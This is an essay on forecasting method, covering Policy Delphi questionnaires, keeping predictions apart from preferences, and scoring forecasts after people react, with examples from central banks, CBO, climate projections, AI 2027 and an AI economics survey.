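The early Delphi studies mostly sought agreement among experts on technical questions. Murray Turoff introduced a different kind, the *Policy Delphi*, in 1969, and *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) includes his instructions for it. He thought a policy issue has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". A Policy Delphi therefore seeks the strongest opposing views and leaves the decision to others, such as a committee that meets afterwards.

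The organisers recruit between ten and fifty people with different interests in the issue. They state the issue, list the options and collect initial positions. They then ask for the reasons behind any disagreements and have the group evaluate those reasons and reconsider the options. The full process takes five rounds, but organisers usually need only three or four because they prepare the obvious issues and options themselves. Participants answer anonymously, so nobody has to defend a position in front of their boss.

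Turoff recommends four rating scales:

| Scale | What participants rate | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability | Options | Very desirable, desirable, undesirable, very undesirable |
| Feasibility | Options | Definitely feasible, possibly feasible, possibly unfeasible, definitely unfeasible |
| Importance | Arguments | Very important, important, slightly important, unimportant |
| Confidence | Arguments | Certain, reliable, risky, unreliable |

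None of the scales has a neutral midpoint, because Turoff wanted participants to think until they could take a side. However, they can always answer "no judgement". He advises against asking for more than two ratings per item. Participants can rate an argument as important even if they think it is false, since other people may believe it.

Separate ratings reveal options that people find desirable but unfeasible, or feasible but undesirable, which a single question about support would hide. Turoff found that such options provoke a good deal of discussion and can lead to new ones. A 1970 study of American civil defence made a similar separation within its statements by asking participants to circle "could" or "could not" in some places and "should" or "should not" in others.

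Turoff also wanted to know whether people disagree because they are unsure of the consequences or because their interests differ. A measure of polarisation by the planner Jerry Schneider can help answer this. It adds up the differences between the average ratings of every pair of subgroups. Suppose that on a scale from 1 (very desirable) to 4 (very undesirable), safety researchers give a law an average of 1.4, officials 2.2 and AI developers 3.0. The differences are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, so the law scores 3.2. A high score suggests that people's positions follow their affiliations, and the organisers can then ask whether the groups expect different consequences or value the same ones differently.

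When participants have strong views, Turoff usually recommends four or more rounds. They often assume at first that their opponents don't understand the problem and that a few short comments will correct them. In the third round they see that the other side still believes it has valid points, and they begin to argue more carefully. A fourth round shows these better arguments to the whole group, and Turoff thinks they could change its views significantly.

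The scales don't separate the layers completely. Turoff defines desirability as "effectiveness or benefits", and a desirable option has a positive effect and little or no negative effect. Someone who would like a safety law to exist but thinks it would achieve nothing has no obvious way to rate it. A "definitely feasible" option needs no further research, faces no political obstacles and is acceptable to the public, so the rating mixes technology with politics. It also leaves out whether anyone will adopt the option. Turoff suggests asking later how probable the more promising options are, assuming that somebody takes certain actions.

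### A questionnaire for one AI law

Suppose parliament is considering a law under which no company may release a highly capable AI system until an independent laboratory has tested it. An accident counts as serious if it kills at least ten people. This questionnaire keeps "how likely", "how effective" and "how desirable" apart:

| Question | Answer | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is parliament to pass the law by the end of 2027? | 0–100% | Likelihood |
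| If parliament passes it in a budget deal, with no major incident beforehand, how likely is a serious accident by the end of 2030? | 0–100% | Effectiveness |
| If parliament drops it from the same budget deal, how likely is a serious accident by then? | 0–100% | Effectiveness |
| How much confidence do you have in your last two answers? | Certain to unreliable | Confidence |
| Do you want parliament to pass the law? | Very desirable to very undesirable, or no judgement | Desirability, given your own beliefs |
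| If everyone agreed that the law halved the risk from 14.8% to 7.4%, what is the most you think the country should pay for it? | An amount of money | Preference, with beliefs held fixed |

As before, the budget deal brings the two accident estimates closer to intervention forecasts. The last question separates people who oppose the law because they think it would fail from people who would oppose it even if it worked. Half of the copies should put the questions about desirability and cost first. If the probabilities differ between the two versions, asking about preferences has influenced them.

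The answers will almost certainly correlate. People who think the law would work will tend to want it, which isn't a sign of bias, because a law's effect is a good reason to support it. A link between wanting the law and expecting it to pass is more suspicious. Suppose supporters give it a 60% chance on average and opponents give it 40%. The supporters may be hopeful, or they may claim that the law will pass in order to create momentum, which they can do even anonymously because their answers still affect the published average. But they may also know more about the bill because they have followed it closely.

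The organisers should therefore ask both groups for reasons and show everyone the same evidence, such as a count of declared votes. If the gap closes, the groups probably had different information. If supporters stay at 60% but can't explain why, hope becomes a better explanation. The organisers shouldn't simply subtract 20 points from the supporters' forecast, or assume that 50% is right because it lies halfway between the groups.

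A lack of correlation doesn't prove that the panel is unbiased. If all 20 members want the law, there are no opponents to compare them with, and every estimate may be too high. Opposite biases can also cancel out, for example if half of the supporters are overconfident and the other half always expect to lose.

### Forecasters who also decide

Some central banks forecast the path of the interest rate that they themselves set. New Zealand's has published such forecasts since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. The banks present them as forecasts that depend on the economy, not as promises. Borrowers and investors react to the forecast, so the bank needs a self-consistent one, which it will still want to follow after they have reacted.

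A central bank can set its own interest rate and still forecast it inaccurately. For several years after 2011, the Swedish central bank repeatedly forecast that its rate would eventually rise, but it kept cutting the rate and took it below zero in February 2015. The bank could have followed any of its earlier forecasts, but it judged that the economy needed a lower rate.

Since 2012, the US Federal Reserve has published a similar-looking chart that partly records preferences. Each policymaker uses dots to mark the interest rates they consider appropriate for the coming years. A policymaker who wants a rate of 3% may expect to be outvoted, so a reader who takes the middle dot as the committee's prediction mistakes opinions about what the rate should be for expectations of what it will be.

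AI developers also forecast things they are trying to bring about. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might "totally fail". In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It still aims for the second.

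A central bank can set its interest rate by a vote. OpenAI can decide how much staff and computing power to give a project, but not whether the research succeeds. Its goal is therefore good evidence of where it will spend money and weaker evidence of when it will have an automated researcher. An ambitious date can also attract investors and employees, which gives the company a reason to choose an early one. OpenAI also defined and measured its research intern itself, whereas anyone can look up an interest rate. An outside forecaster should write down now what would count as an automated researcher, before the company announces that it has one. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

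Several tests help to tell a plan from a prediction:

- **Ask for the chance of failure.** Someone making a prediction should be able to give one. A manager may refuse because admitting a 60% chance of missing the date would discourage the team.
- **See what bad news changes.** If a promising training method fails, a forecaster moves the date or lowers the probability. A planner may keep the date and hire more people.
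- **Imagine that the speaker stops trying.** If OpenAI gave up on automating research, its goal would lapse. A prediction that some company will do it by March 2028 would become less likely but would still make sense.
- **Ask what the speaker expects from somebody else.** A company that gives itself until March 2028 but expects an equally capable rival to need until 2030 is probably describing its ambition, unless it can point to an advantage.

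By these tests, OpenAI's March 2028 date is a plan. Altman acknowledged that the company might fail but did not say how likely that was. A central bank's path is mostly a prediction, because the bank revises it when the news changes. In a layered forecast, a forecaster can enter the OpenAI date twice, as the company's preference and as evidence of what it will do, but needs a separate estimate of the probability that OpenAI succeeds by then. If a company had met four of its last ten comparable targets on time (an invented record), 40% would be a sensible starting point, provided that it had not redefined any of those four.

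### Two decision-makers and one forecast

Preferences enter the analysis after the probabilities are complete. In the earlier regulation example, the intervention forecasts of an accident were 14.8% without the law and 7.4% with it. Suppose the law costs 5 units, where a unit is any measure that lets people compare costs with losses. Someone who values the loss from an accident at 100 units expects the law to save (0.148 − 0.074) × 100 = 7.4 units, which is more than it costs, so they choose the law. Someone who values the loss at 50 units expects to save only 3.7 units, so they do not.

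Both have used the forecast correctly. The law is worth its cost to anyone who values the loss at more than about 68 units (5 divided by 0.074). A forecaster who doesn't know the client's values can publish that break-even figure and let the client make the comparison.

The example also shows that a small distortion can change a decision. If the person who wants the law told the other that the risk without it was 17.5%, the saving would appear to be 0.101 × 50, or just over 5 units, and both would act. That exaggerates the risk by only 2.7 percentage points, and experts often differ by much more, so probably nobody would notice. Asking both people for their valuations before they see the probabilities makes it harder for either person to adjust the valuations to suit the probabilities, or the reverse.

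Alongside valuations, Sarma and colleagues list constraints, the available options and tolerance for risk as things people bring to a decision. A minister may value the loss at 100 units but lack the votes to pass the law. Someone who values it at 50 may still give up 5 units to avoid the chance of losing everything at once, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. Raising the forecast's accident probability to reflect this caution would give the same decision here, but it would make the forecast wrong for everyone else who used it.

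### Working back from a wanted future

*Backcasting* begins with a vision of a desirable future and identifies the steps needed to reach it, according to the OECD's *Futures & Foresight*. The method is close to what Jantsch called normative forecasting.

Suppose a ministry wants independent laboratories to test every highly capable AI system before release from January 2030. Working backwards from that date, the ministry finds that enough trained testers have to be ready by the end of 2029, a regulator has to start accrediting laboratories in 2028, and parliament has to pass the law in 2027. This backcast identifies the necessary steps but not how likely they are. To turn it into a forecast, someone has to estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened. If parliament has a 50% chance of passing the law, the regulator an 80% chance of then starting on time, and the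 laboratories a 60% chance of then finding enough testers, the chance of completing all three steps is 24%.

Each step is at least as likely to succeed as to fail, so a reader who sees only the route may think the goal is probable. The separate estimates also show where help would be useful. If early funding for training raised the chance of finding enough testers from 60% to 90%, the chance of reaching the goal would rise to 36%.

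Backcasting can also start from an undesirable future and look for ways to avoid it. The OECD warns that organisations which deny possibilities they find unpalatable may be totally unprepared for them, and a ministry that backcasts only from its own goal can easily make this mistake. It could instead start from a serious accident in 2030, caused by an AI system that had passed its test, and ask how that could happen. Perhaps the testers missed a fault, or the company changed the system after the test. Backcasting from the goal would not reveal either possibility, because the ministry could fully reach its goal and still have the accident.

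### Is the choice of question already a preference?

A critic can object that forecasters never keep preferences out of their work, because choosing what to forecast is a value judgement. Cremer and Kemp made this point about definitions of existential risk, and it also applies to the two decision-makers' forecast, which estimated accidents in detail but treated the cost of the law as a fixed 5 units. If testing also delayed a useful medicine, that figure would be too low, and leaving out the delay would favour the law even though every published percentage was an honest estimate.

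The philosopher Richard Rudner took the objection further in 1953, arguing that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. A layered forecast follows Jeffrey's advice, and it is hard to see how a planner whose values differ from the forecaster's could use it if it didn't.

 

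Jeffrey's reply doesn't remove every value judgement. The forecaster still has to decide which data to exclude and when to stop looking for more, and someone who worries mainly about missed dangers may search harder for signs of danger. But values affect the choice of a question much more than they should affect its answer. Once a supporter and an opponent of the law agree to forecast whether an AI accident will kill at least ten people by the end of 2030, their views on the law give neither of them a reason to change the percentage.

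The best protection is to let people with different values choose some of the questions. Turoff found that votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording, so he let participants propose new wordings, which the organisers added as separate items. He also recommended inviting a few devil's advocates. For the testing law, a safety group might ask about accidents, a developer about delayed products and a patients' association about delayed medicines. Forecasters won't have time for every question, so they should publish a list of the ones they left out. Readers could then see, for example, that a panel that estimated deaths from accidents didn't estimate deaths from delayed medicines.

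## Scoring a forecast after people have reacted

Suppose a forecaster warns of a serious AI accident, governments tighten their rules, and 2030 passes without one. The forecaster claims that the warning worked, and a critic replies that the danger was never real. Both claims fit the lack of an accident, so whoever scores the forecast needs other evidence, most of which must be recorded before the result is known.

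The sociologist Wendell Bell, a leading theorist of futures studies, called a prediction "presumptively true" if people had good reason to believe it when they heard it, and "terminally true" if it turned out true. A 1998 review of his main book in the newsletter Actuarial Futures paraphrases his view of people whose reasonable beliefs prove false: "what they believed was wrong, not that they were wrong to believe it". Bell's standard is fairly demanding, because a belief about the future has to survive serious attempts to refute it.

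A scorer should record whether a forecaster's reasons were good and also score every part of the forecast that events tested. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a justified warning can prove false when people heed it, and a forecaster can be right by luck, for instance by predicting a quiet 2030 without knowing anything about AI. Judging forecasters only by their reasons would also be a mistake. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, described an experiment from a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies. The organisers judged some participants on their reasoning, some on their accuracy and some on both. Those judged on reasoning gave better explanations, which helped other people to forecast, but their own forecasts were less accurate. Those judged on accuracy showed the opposite pattern, and those judged on both came in between.

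### Two missing doublings

The illustrative trend entry forecast a time horizon of 128 hours after a year, starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months. Suppose the horizon turns out to be only 32 hours, and that a six-month pause stopped all progress during the year. Because the trend is exponential, it is best to measure the error in doublings:

log₂(128 / 32) = 2

At the forecast pace, six months of growth is 6/4 = 1.5 doublings. If the trend forecast had been perfect, the figure after correcting for the pause would have been about 45 hours. The remaining half a doubling, from 45 hours down to 32, is trend error.

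The forecast range needs the same correction. The published range was 52 to 256 hours, based on doubling times of seven to three months. With only six months of growth, those doubling times give 29 to 64 hours. The result of 32 hours is well below the published range but inside the corrected one, so it is barely consistent with the forecaster's view of the technology.

The other 1.5 doublings, which the pause accounts for, still count, but in the reaction layer, where the forecaster should have recorded the chance of such a pause. A forecaster who gave it 10% has a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81 on that question, while someone who gave it 50% has 0.25. The 10% estimate hurt an insurer who relied on the overall forecast, no matter how good the trend forecast was.

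A minister who wants to know what the pause achieved has to divide the two doublings differently. The horizon doubled once in six months of work, so the true doubling time was six months, not four. Without the pause, it would have doubled twice in the year and reached 64 hours. The pause therefore cost one doubling, and the slower trend cost the other:

| Question | Due to the pause | Due to the slower trend |
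|---|---|---|
| How good was the trend forecast, given the pause? | 1.5 doublings | 0.5 doublings |
| What did the pause achieve, given the true trend? | 1 doubling | 1 doubling |

Both answers are correct, but a forecaster who chooses between them afterwards can choose the more flattering one, so the forecast should specify which one the scorer will use.

The scorer also needs to know how complete the pause was. If researchers kept developing new methods and made half the usual progress, the pause accounts for only 0.75 doublings at the forecast pace, and the trend error rises to 1.25.

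### Budget errors with and without policy changes

The Congressional Budget Office does similar accounting for the US budget. When it revises its baseline, it sorts the changes into three groups: legislative (new laws), economic (such as growth and interest rates) and technical (everything else). When it reviews its accuracy each year, it removes the effects of new laws before measuring the error, as its director told Congress in *The Accuracy of CBO's Recent Baseline Projections* (Swagel 2024). This is fair because the baseline isn't meant to predict new laws.

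The review of fiscal year 2025 by CBO (2026) shows how much depends on what counts as a policy change. The administration raised tariffs soon after CBO had finished its January 2025 projections. It did so without a new law, and CBO has traditionally counted such decisions as projection errors because their effects can be hard to separate from everything else. This time it also published the results without customs duties:

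| January 2025 projection for 2025 | With customs duties | Without customs duties |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $203 billion too low | $89 billion too low |
| Spending | $102 billion too low | $102 billion too low |
| Deficit | $101 billion too high | $13 billion too low |

CBO was slightly too optimistic about the deficit on the matters it tried to predict, although someone who saw only the $101 billion would think it had been too pessimistic. The $13 billion understates how far off its predictions were, because it is the difference between two much larger errors that nearly cancelled out. The exclusion is also rough, since tariffs affect income tax receipts.

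CBO adjusts for each new law using the official estimate from around the time the law passed. If that estimate was wrong, the mistake stays in the measured error. AI forecasters could do the same by writing down in advance how much progress a month's pause would prevent, and keeping to that figure when they score the forecast.

Even after adjusting for new laws, CBO (2025) found that its projection of spending for fiscal year 2024 was 6% too low, about twice its usual error. AI forecasters who use CBO's categories should add one for decisions by presidents, regulators and companies, because most of the important reactions to AI in 2026 were not laws. Under CBO's traditional rule, a company's pause would count as the forecaster's mistake about the technology.

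### Climate projections with the actual emissions

Climate scientists have gone further and redone the comparison using what people actually did. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues evaluated 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten were consistent with the warming that followed. But each projection combined a climate model with assumptions about future emissions, which climate modellers have no special skill at predicting. The team therefore also compared warming with *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. When they allowed for the actual forcing, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

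James Hansen's 1988 climate projection shows the difference. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about half. Much of the excess came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, which include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans and refrigerators. Governments had meanwhile agreed to restrict CFCs. Hansen's model was about right on how strongly the climate responds to a given forcing, but it assumed too much forcing.

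The test is fair because scientists estimate forcing separately from temperature, and Hausfather's team applied it to every projection, including those that already looked accurate. Three projections still failed. AI forecasters have no equally good measure of what drives progress. The computing power used in training is the obvious candidate, but companies often keep it secret.

### Three warnings that people heeded

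The warnings in the table below all preceded a large response and an outcome much milder than the worst predictions.

| Case | Forecast | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | From 1974, chemists warned that CFCs would destroy part of the ozone layer | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its amendments phased out CFCs | The ozone layer is slowly recovering |
| Year 2000 | Computers that stored years as two digits would fail, with effects ranging from nuisance to recession | Organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs | Few serious failures |
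| Covid | About 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything | People stayed at home, and a national lockdown began on 23 March 2020 | Roughly 75,000 deaths in the UK by the end of 2020 |

The evidence about what would have happened if people had not reacted is strongest for ozone. Chemists could study the reactions in a laboratory, and aircraft measurements over Antarctica in 1987 linked chlorine from CFCs to the loss of ozone. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues used this chemistry to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. Their result also depends on a guess about human behavior, that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would have grown by 3% a year. Simulations of shorter periods depend less on such guesses. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that without the treaty the Antarctic ozone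 hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013.

The chemists were right about the cause of ozone loss and the need to act, but their early models underestimated the loss over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted the hole there, which British scientists reported in 1985.

The obvious way to judge whether preparations for the year 2000 problem were needed is to compare those who prepared thoroughly with those who did not. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small organisations that had done little also had few problems, which suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary. But the late starters often depended less on computers, and many received corrected software from suppliers who had repaired it for other customers. Some faults were real, including one that made a hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculate pregnant women's ages after the date change and give more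 than 150 of them wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

The best evidence came from programmers who set the clocks on test systems forward and watched what failed. Their results support the narrow forecast that many unrepaired systems would malfunction. They give much less support to economist Edward Yardeni's forecast of a 70% chance of a global recession, because a recession would have required many simultaneous failures that people couldn't quickly repair.

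In a report published on 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson projected 510,000 Covid deaths if there were no official measures and no spontaneous change in behaviour, a condition the team called unlikely. The team also projected about 250,000 deaths if the government slowed the epidemic without trying to stop it. Researchers could still check parts of the projection, such as the assumption that about 0.9% of infected people would die. A later antibody survey in England gave almost the same figure.

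The effect of the lockdown itself is much harder to determine. Another Imperial study estimated that official measures saved about three million lives in 11 European countries by early May 2020, but it attributed nearly all the fall in transmission to those measures. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared American businesses in neighbouring areas with different rules. They found that legal restrictions explained only about seven percentage points of a 60-point fall in customer visits, and that people were mostly staying away by choice.

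Sweden never had a general lockdown, and about 10,000 Swedes died of Covid in 2020. At the death rate in Imperial's worst case, nearly 0.8% of the population, about 80,000 would have died. But Swedes also changed their behaviour, and their government banned large gatherings, so Sweden shows what can happen without a lockdown, but not without any response. Britain's gap between 510,000 and 75,000 deaths combines the effects of official measures, private caution and deaths that came after 2020, so it can't all be credited to the lockdown and doesn't prove that the model was wrong.

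AI forecasters have no theory as well tested as ozone chemistry, but they can copy the programmers who moved computer clocks forward to test their systems. A laboratory can remove the safeguards from an AI system in a sealed test environment and see how often it does something dangerous. This would test one of the main reasons for the 30% estimate without leaving the public unprotected, though it would not reveal the chance of an accident in the outside world.

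### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has been scoring its scenario, *AI 2027*, against actual events. For each measurable prediction, it compares the actual pace of change with the scenario's pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, published in August, raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%.

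The result depends on the method of averaging. The 65% figure comes from weighting each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The group had a sensible reason to average by category, since it cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies own. Its choice would be more convincing if it had been made before the group saw the results.

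Some of the errors have little to do with the speed of progress. The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI software research scored badly. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had changed its mind about the starting level. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the group's 2025 model but only 0.66 times the pace of the one on its original graph, which contained a mistake. A layered score would list errors in the starting value or a graph separately from errors in the trend.

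A pace below 100% does not necessarily mean the forecast failed, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, so slower progress was likely from the start. The group's pace figures therefore measure progress against a fast scenario, not how accurate its members' beliefs were.

The group grades most government reactions in words and leaves them out of the pace figure. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power by mid-2026, but according to the August update, this does not seem to have happened. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, contained errors about both policy and technology. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI also beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, about three years before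 he expected.

Neither grading separates the effect of the 2026 development pauses from slower technical progress. The February grading came too early to do so. The August grading, published two days before OpenAI announced its first pause, compares the scenario with actual progress and does not correct for lost time.

So far, the correction for pauses would be small. Suppose every developer had stopped all work for 25 days, the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses. About 550 days passed between the publication of *AI 2027* and early October 2026. If measured progress over that period was 75% of the scenario's pace, progress on the other 525 days was about 79% of it. The pauses would then explain about four points of the 25-point shortfall, and probably fewer, since most developers kept working. The hold on OpenAI's largest planned training run is harder to correct for, because any effect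 on measured capabilities would appear only when the model would have been ready.

A longer pause would matter much more, because Kokotajlo uses the grading to make new forecasts. He calculates that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would produce an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% would produce one in early 2028. If a long pause lowered the measured pace to 60% and nobody corrected for it, he would conclude that the technology itself was developing more slowly. The uncorrected pace would be the wrong input for a forecast that assumes progress as fast as is technically feasible. Someone grading the whole scenario, which includes governments' reactions, should not correct for the pause.

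### An excuse for every failure

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update whose title says that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, now looks likely in 2027 after all. Eight days later, the group published a proposal for slowing development. If governments or companies adopt some version of it and no intelligence explosion happens in 2027, the group could say that one would have happened had nobody acted. That may be true, but forecasters can say the same after any failed warning.

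Tetlock compares such arguments to running experiments in which the researcher invents the data for the control group. He once asked experts whether the Soviet Union would have survived into the 1990s if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think so and liberals tended not to, and the answers followed ideology closely enough to have served as a measure of it. People also tend to experience these claims as facts rather than guesses about an imaginary world.

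A single outcome can be weak evidence about which forecaster was right. Suppose an alarmed forecaster puts the risk of an accident at 30% without a response and 5% with one, while a sceptic puts it at 6% and 5%. If governments respond and no accident happens, the result favours neither forecaster, because both gave it a 95% chance. If governments do nothing and no accident happens, the result favours the sceptic, who gave it a 94% chance, over the alarmed forecaster, who gave it 70%, but only by about 1.3 to 1. After ten independent dangers with these same odds, no response and no accident, the evidence would favour the sceptic by about 19 to 1. A record of ignored warnings is therefore far more useful for judging a forecaster than one warning that people heeded.

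Tetlock suggests another indirect test. Before the invasion of Iraq, some forecasters might have predicted what would happen both with and without an invasion. Those who correctly foresaw the sectarian conflict may deserve more trust in their forecasts for the world without an invasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that this works only if both forecasts draw on the same knowledge. Someone who correctly predicts that parliament will regulate AI has shown that they understand parliament, but this gives little reason to trust their 30% forecast.

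Imagining alternatives in detail can lead people to overestimate their probabilities. When researchers asked people to consider specific ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent, the probabilities people gave the various outcomes added up to far more than 100%. Anyone defending a failed warning should therefore give probabilities for all the ways events could have gone without the response, including those in which nothing happened, and check that they add up to 100%.

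### Rules to fix in advance

*Intermediate indicators* can catch a trend error before a pause hides it. In the two-doubling example, suppose the pause took up the second half of the year. The forecast for the sixth month was 45 hours, but the horizon had reached only 32. It was already half a doubling short before the pause began, so the pause can't explain that part of the error. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but wishes it had also made intermediate ones.

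An indicator tests a forecast only if the forecaster has said how the two are connected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people may expect human-level AI to take a long time because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, rather than because they expect slow progress on benchmarks. A year of rapidly rising scores would not count against their forecast. The forecaster should therefore write down how each possible reading would affect the final estimate. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, similarly lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each of its verdicts.

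*Dated policy assumptions* determine which reactions the forecaster can subtract. CBO could separate out the effect of the 2025 tariff increases because its January projection assumed the tariffs in place on 17 January. The 128-hour forecast assumes policies as practised on 1 October 2026, so a pause ordered in November counts as a new reaction. The forecaster can't blame slow progress on a safety test that companies were already carrying out in September, because the forecast already assumed it.

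*Comparison groups* help separate the effect of a policy from the trend. Suppose the six-month pause applied to only some developers. If the others reached 64 hours by the end of the year, the technology was doubling every six months and the paused developers lost one doubling. If the others reached 128 hours, the trend forecast was right and the paused developers lost more than six months of progress, perhaps because staff left. The forecaster should name the groups beforehand and record how the pause might affect developers outside it. If those developers hired the departing staff, their progress would overstate what everyone could have achieved without a pause.

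*Rules for voiding* define when a conditional forecast no longer counts because its condition failed. Without them, a trivial event can make a forecast impossible to refute. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, wrote in November 2026 that he would be surprised if "we do nothing to slow down" and nothing close to an AI that fully automates AI research appears by the end of 2028. OpenAI had already paused training twice when he wrote this, so a strict reader could say the condition had already failed. A workable rule for the 128-hour forecast might ignore halts of less than two weeks in total, correct for halts of up to six months at a rate fixed in advance, and void the forecast after anything longer. Someone other than the forecaster should decide which case applies.

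Voiding also gives forecasters an incentive to choose conditions that will probably fail. A forecaster who issues 20 alarming forecasts "if nobody responds" and has 18 voided has almost no record on the danger itself. Sarma and colleagues count a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, so scorers should publish the number voided beside the score. They should also ask for the probability of each condition and score it whether or not the forecast is voided. If the forecaster had given each of the 20 conditions a 90% chance of holding, the 18 failures would greatly worsen the score for the reaction layer, though the trend layer would remain untested in those cases.

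## Reading published AI forecasts layer by layer

Few published AI forecasts separate trend, reactions and preferences. A reader can often recover these layers by asking what trend the forecast assumes, whose reactions it includes, what it is conditional on, and where preferences enter. It also helps to ask what someone who read only the headline would get wrong.

Four well-known forecasts show how this works. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on the US economy by the Forecasting Research Institute and economists from several universities. *AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which has since published updated dates. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives civil servants five futures to test policies against. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers on when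 machines would outperform people. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, call this the most recent large survey of its kind.

| | Economic study | *AI 2027* and updates | *AI Scenarios 2030* | AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030, with probabilities | AI speeds up its own development | Progress slows, continues or takes off, without probabilities | Each respondent's own |
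| Reactions included | Whatever each respondent expects | A detailed story in the scenario, no slowdowns in the updates | Everyone's except the UK government's | Any that respondents don't consider a major disruption |
| Conditions | The three levels of progress and, separately, six policies | One decision separates the two endings; the updates assume the fastest feasible progress | No UK policy intervention | Science continues without major negative disruption |
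| Preferences | Separate questions on which policies to adopt | Neither ending is a recommendation | The choice of futures to include | A separate question on the best pace of progress |
| Likely misreading | "Rapid AI will destroy ten million jobs if nobody responds" | "The group predicts 2027 and recommends the slowdown" | "The government expects one of these five futures" | "Employers will take until 2116 to use what AI can do in 2047" |

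### What 2.5% growth includes

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They had invited 4,866 experts, and under 3% of them are in the final sample. The survey took about eight hours, so it probably attracted people with a particular interest in the subject. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers reweighted their answers to correct for this.

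All the groups had a median forecast of about 2.5% annual growth up to 2030. Respondents also made forecasts for three scenarios that describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or even days, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, against 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress. Their median forecasts were as follows:

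| Outcome | Unconditional | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 75.0% | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Economists expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s under rapid progress, while the AI experts expected 5.3%. The abstract's "around 4%" roughly summarizes what experts said, and is half a percentage point too high if quoted as the economists' forecast.

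The headline is close to a weighted average of the scenarios. With 2.6% growth under moderate progress, the economists' figures give

0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% = 2.5%

Medians don't always average this neatly, but the calculation shows that the headline forecast depends little on the pace of AI progress. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28% and the chances of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, average growth would rise only to 2.6%. Economists give a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but they still forecast only 2.5% because they think slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population will limit AI's effect on growth.

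The conditional figures leave the policy response open. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use. They didn't say what governments would do, so respondents had to rely on their own expectations. One economist explained a forecast of wealth inequality by writing, "This all depends on policy response." The 3.3% figure is therefore conditional on what AI can do, but it averages over the policy responses that respondents thought possible.

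The 14% chance of the rapid scenario also depends on policy. A government that slowed AI development would make that scenario less likely, so the economists' estimates should already allow for that possibility. A planner who assumes the 14% ignores government interference, and then lowers it because a law might slow AI down, counts the law's effect twice.

This complicates one of the study's main findings, that economists disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy and very little about how fast AI will advance. For growth up to 2030, disagreement between economists about the same scenario accounts for about 16% of the total variance in their forecasts, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for only 0.3%. Most of the remainder is each economist's own uncertainty. But two economists who imagine the same AI systems may still expect different policies,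 such as one expecting Congress to tax the profits from AI and the other expecting it to do nothing. The 16% therefore includes disagreement about both economics and politics, and only a question that held policy fixed could separate them.

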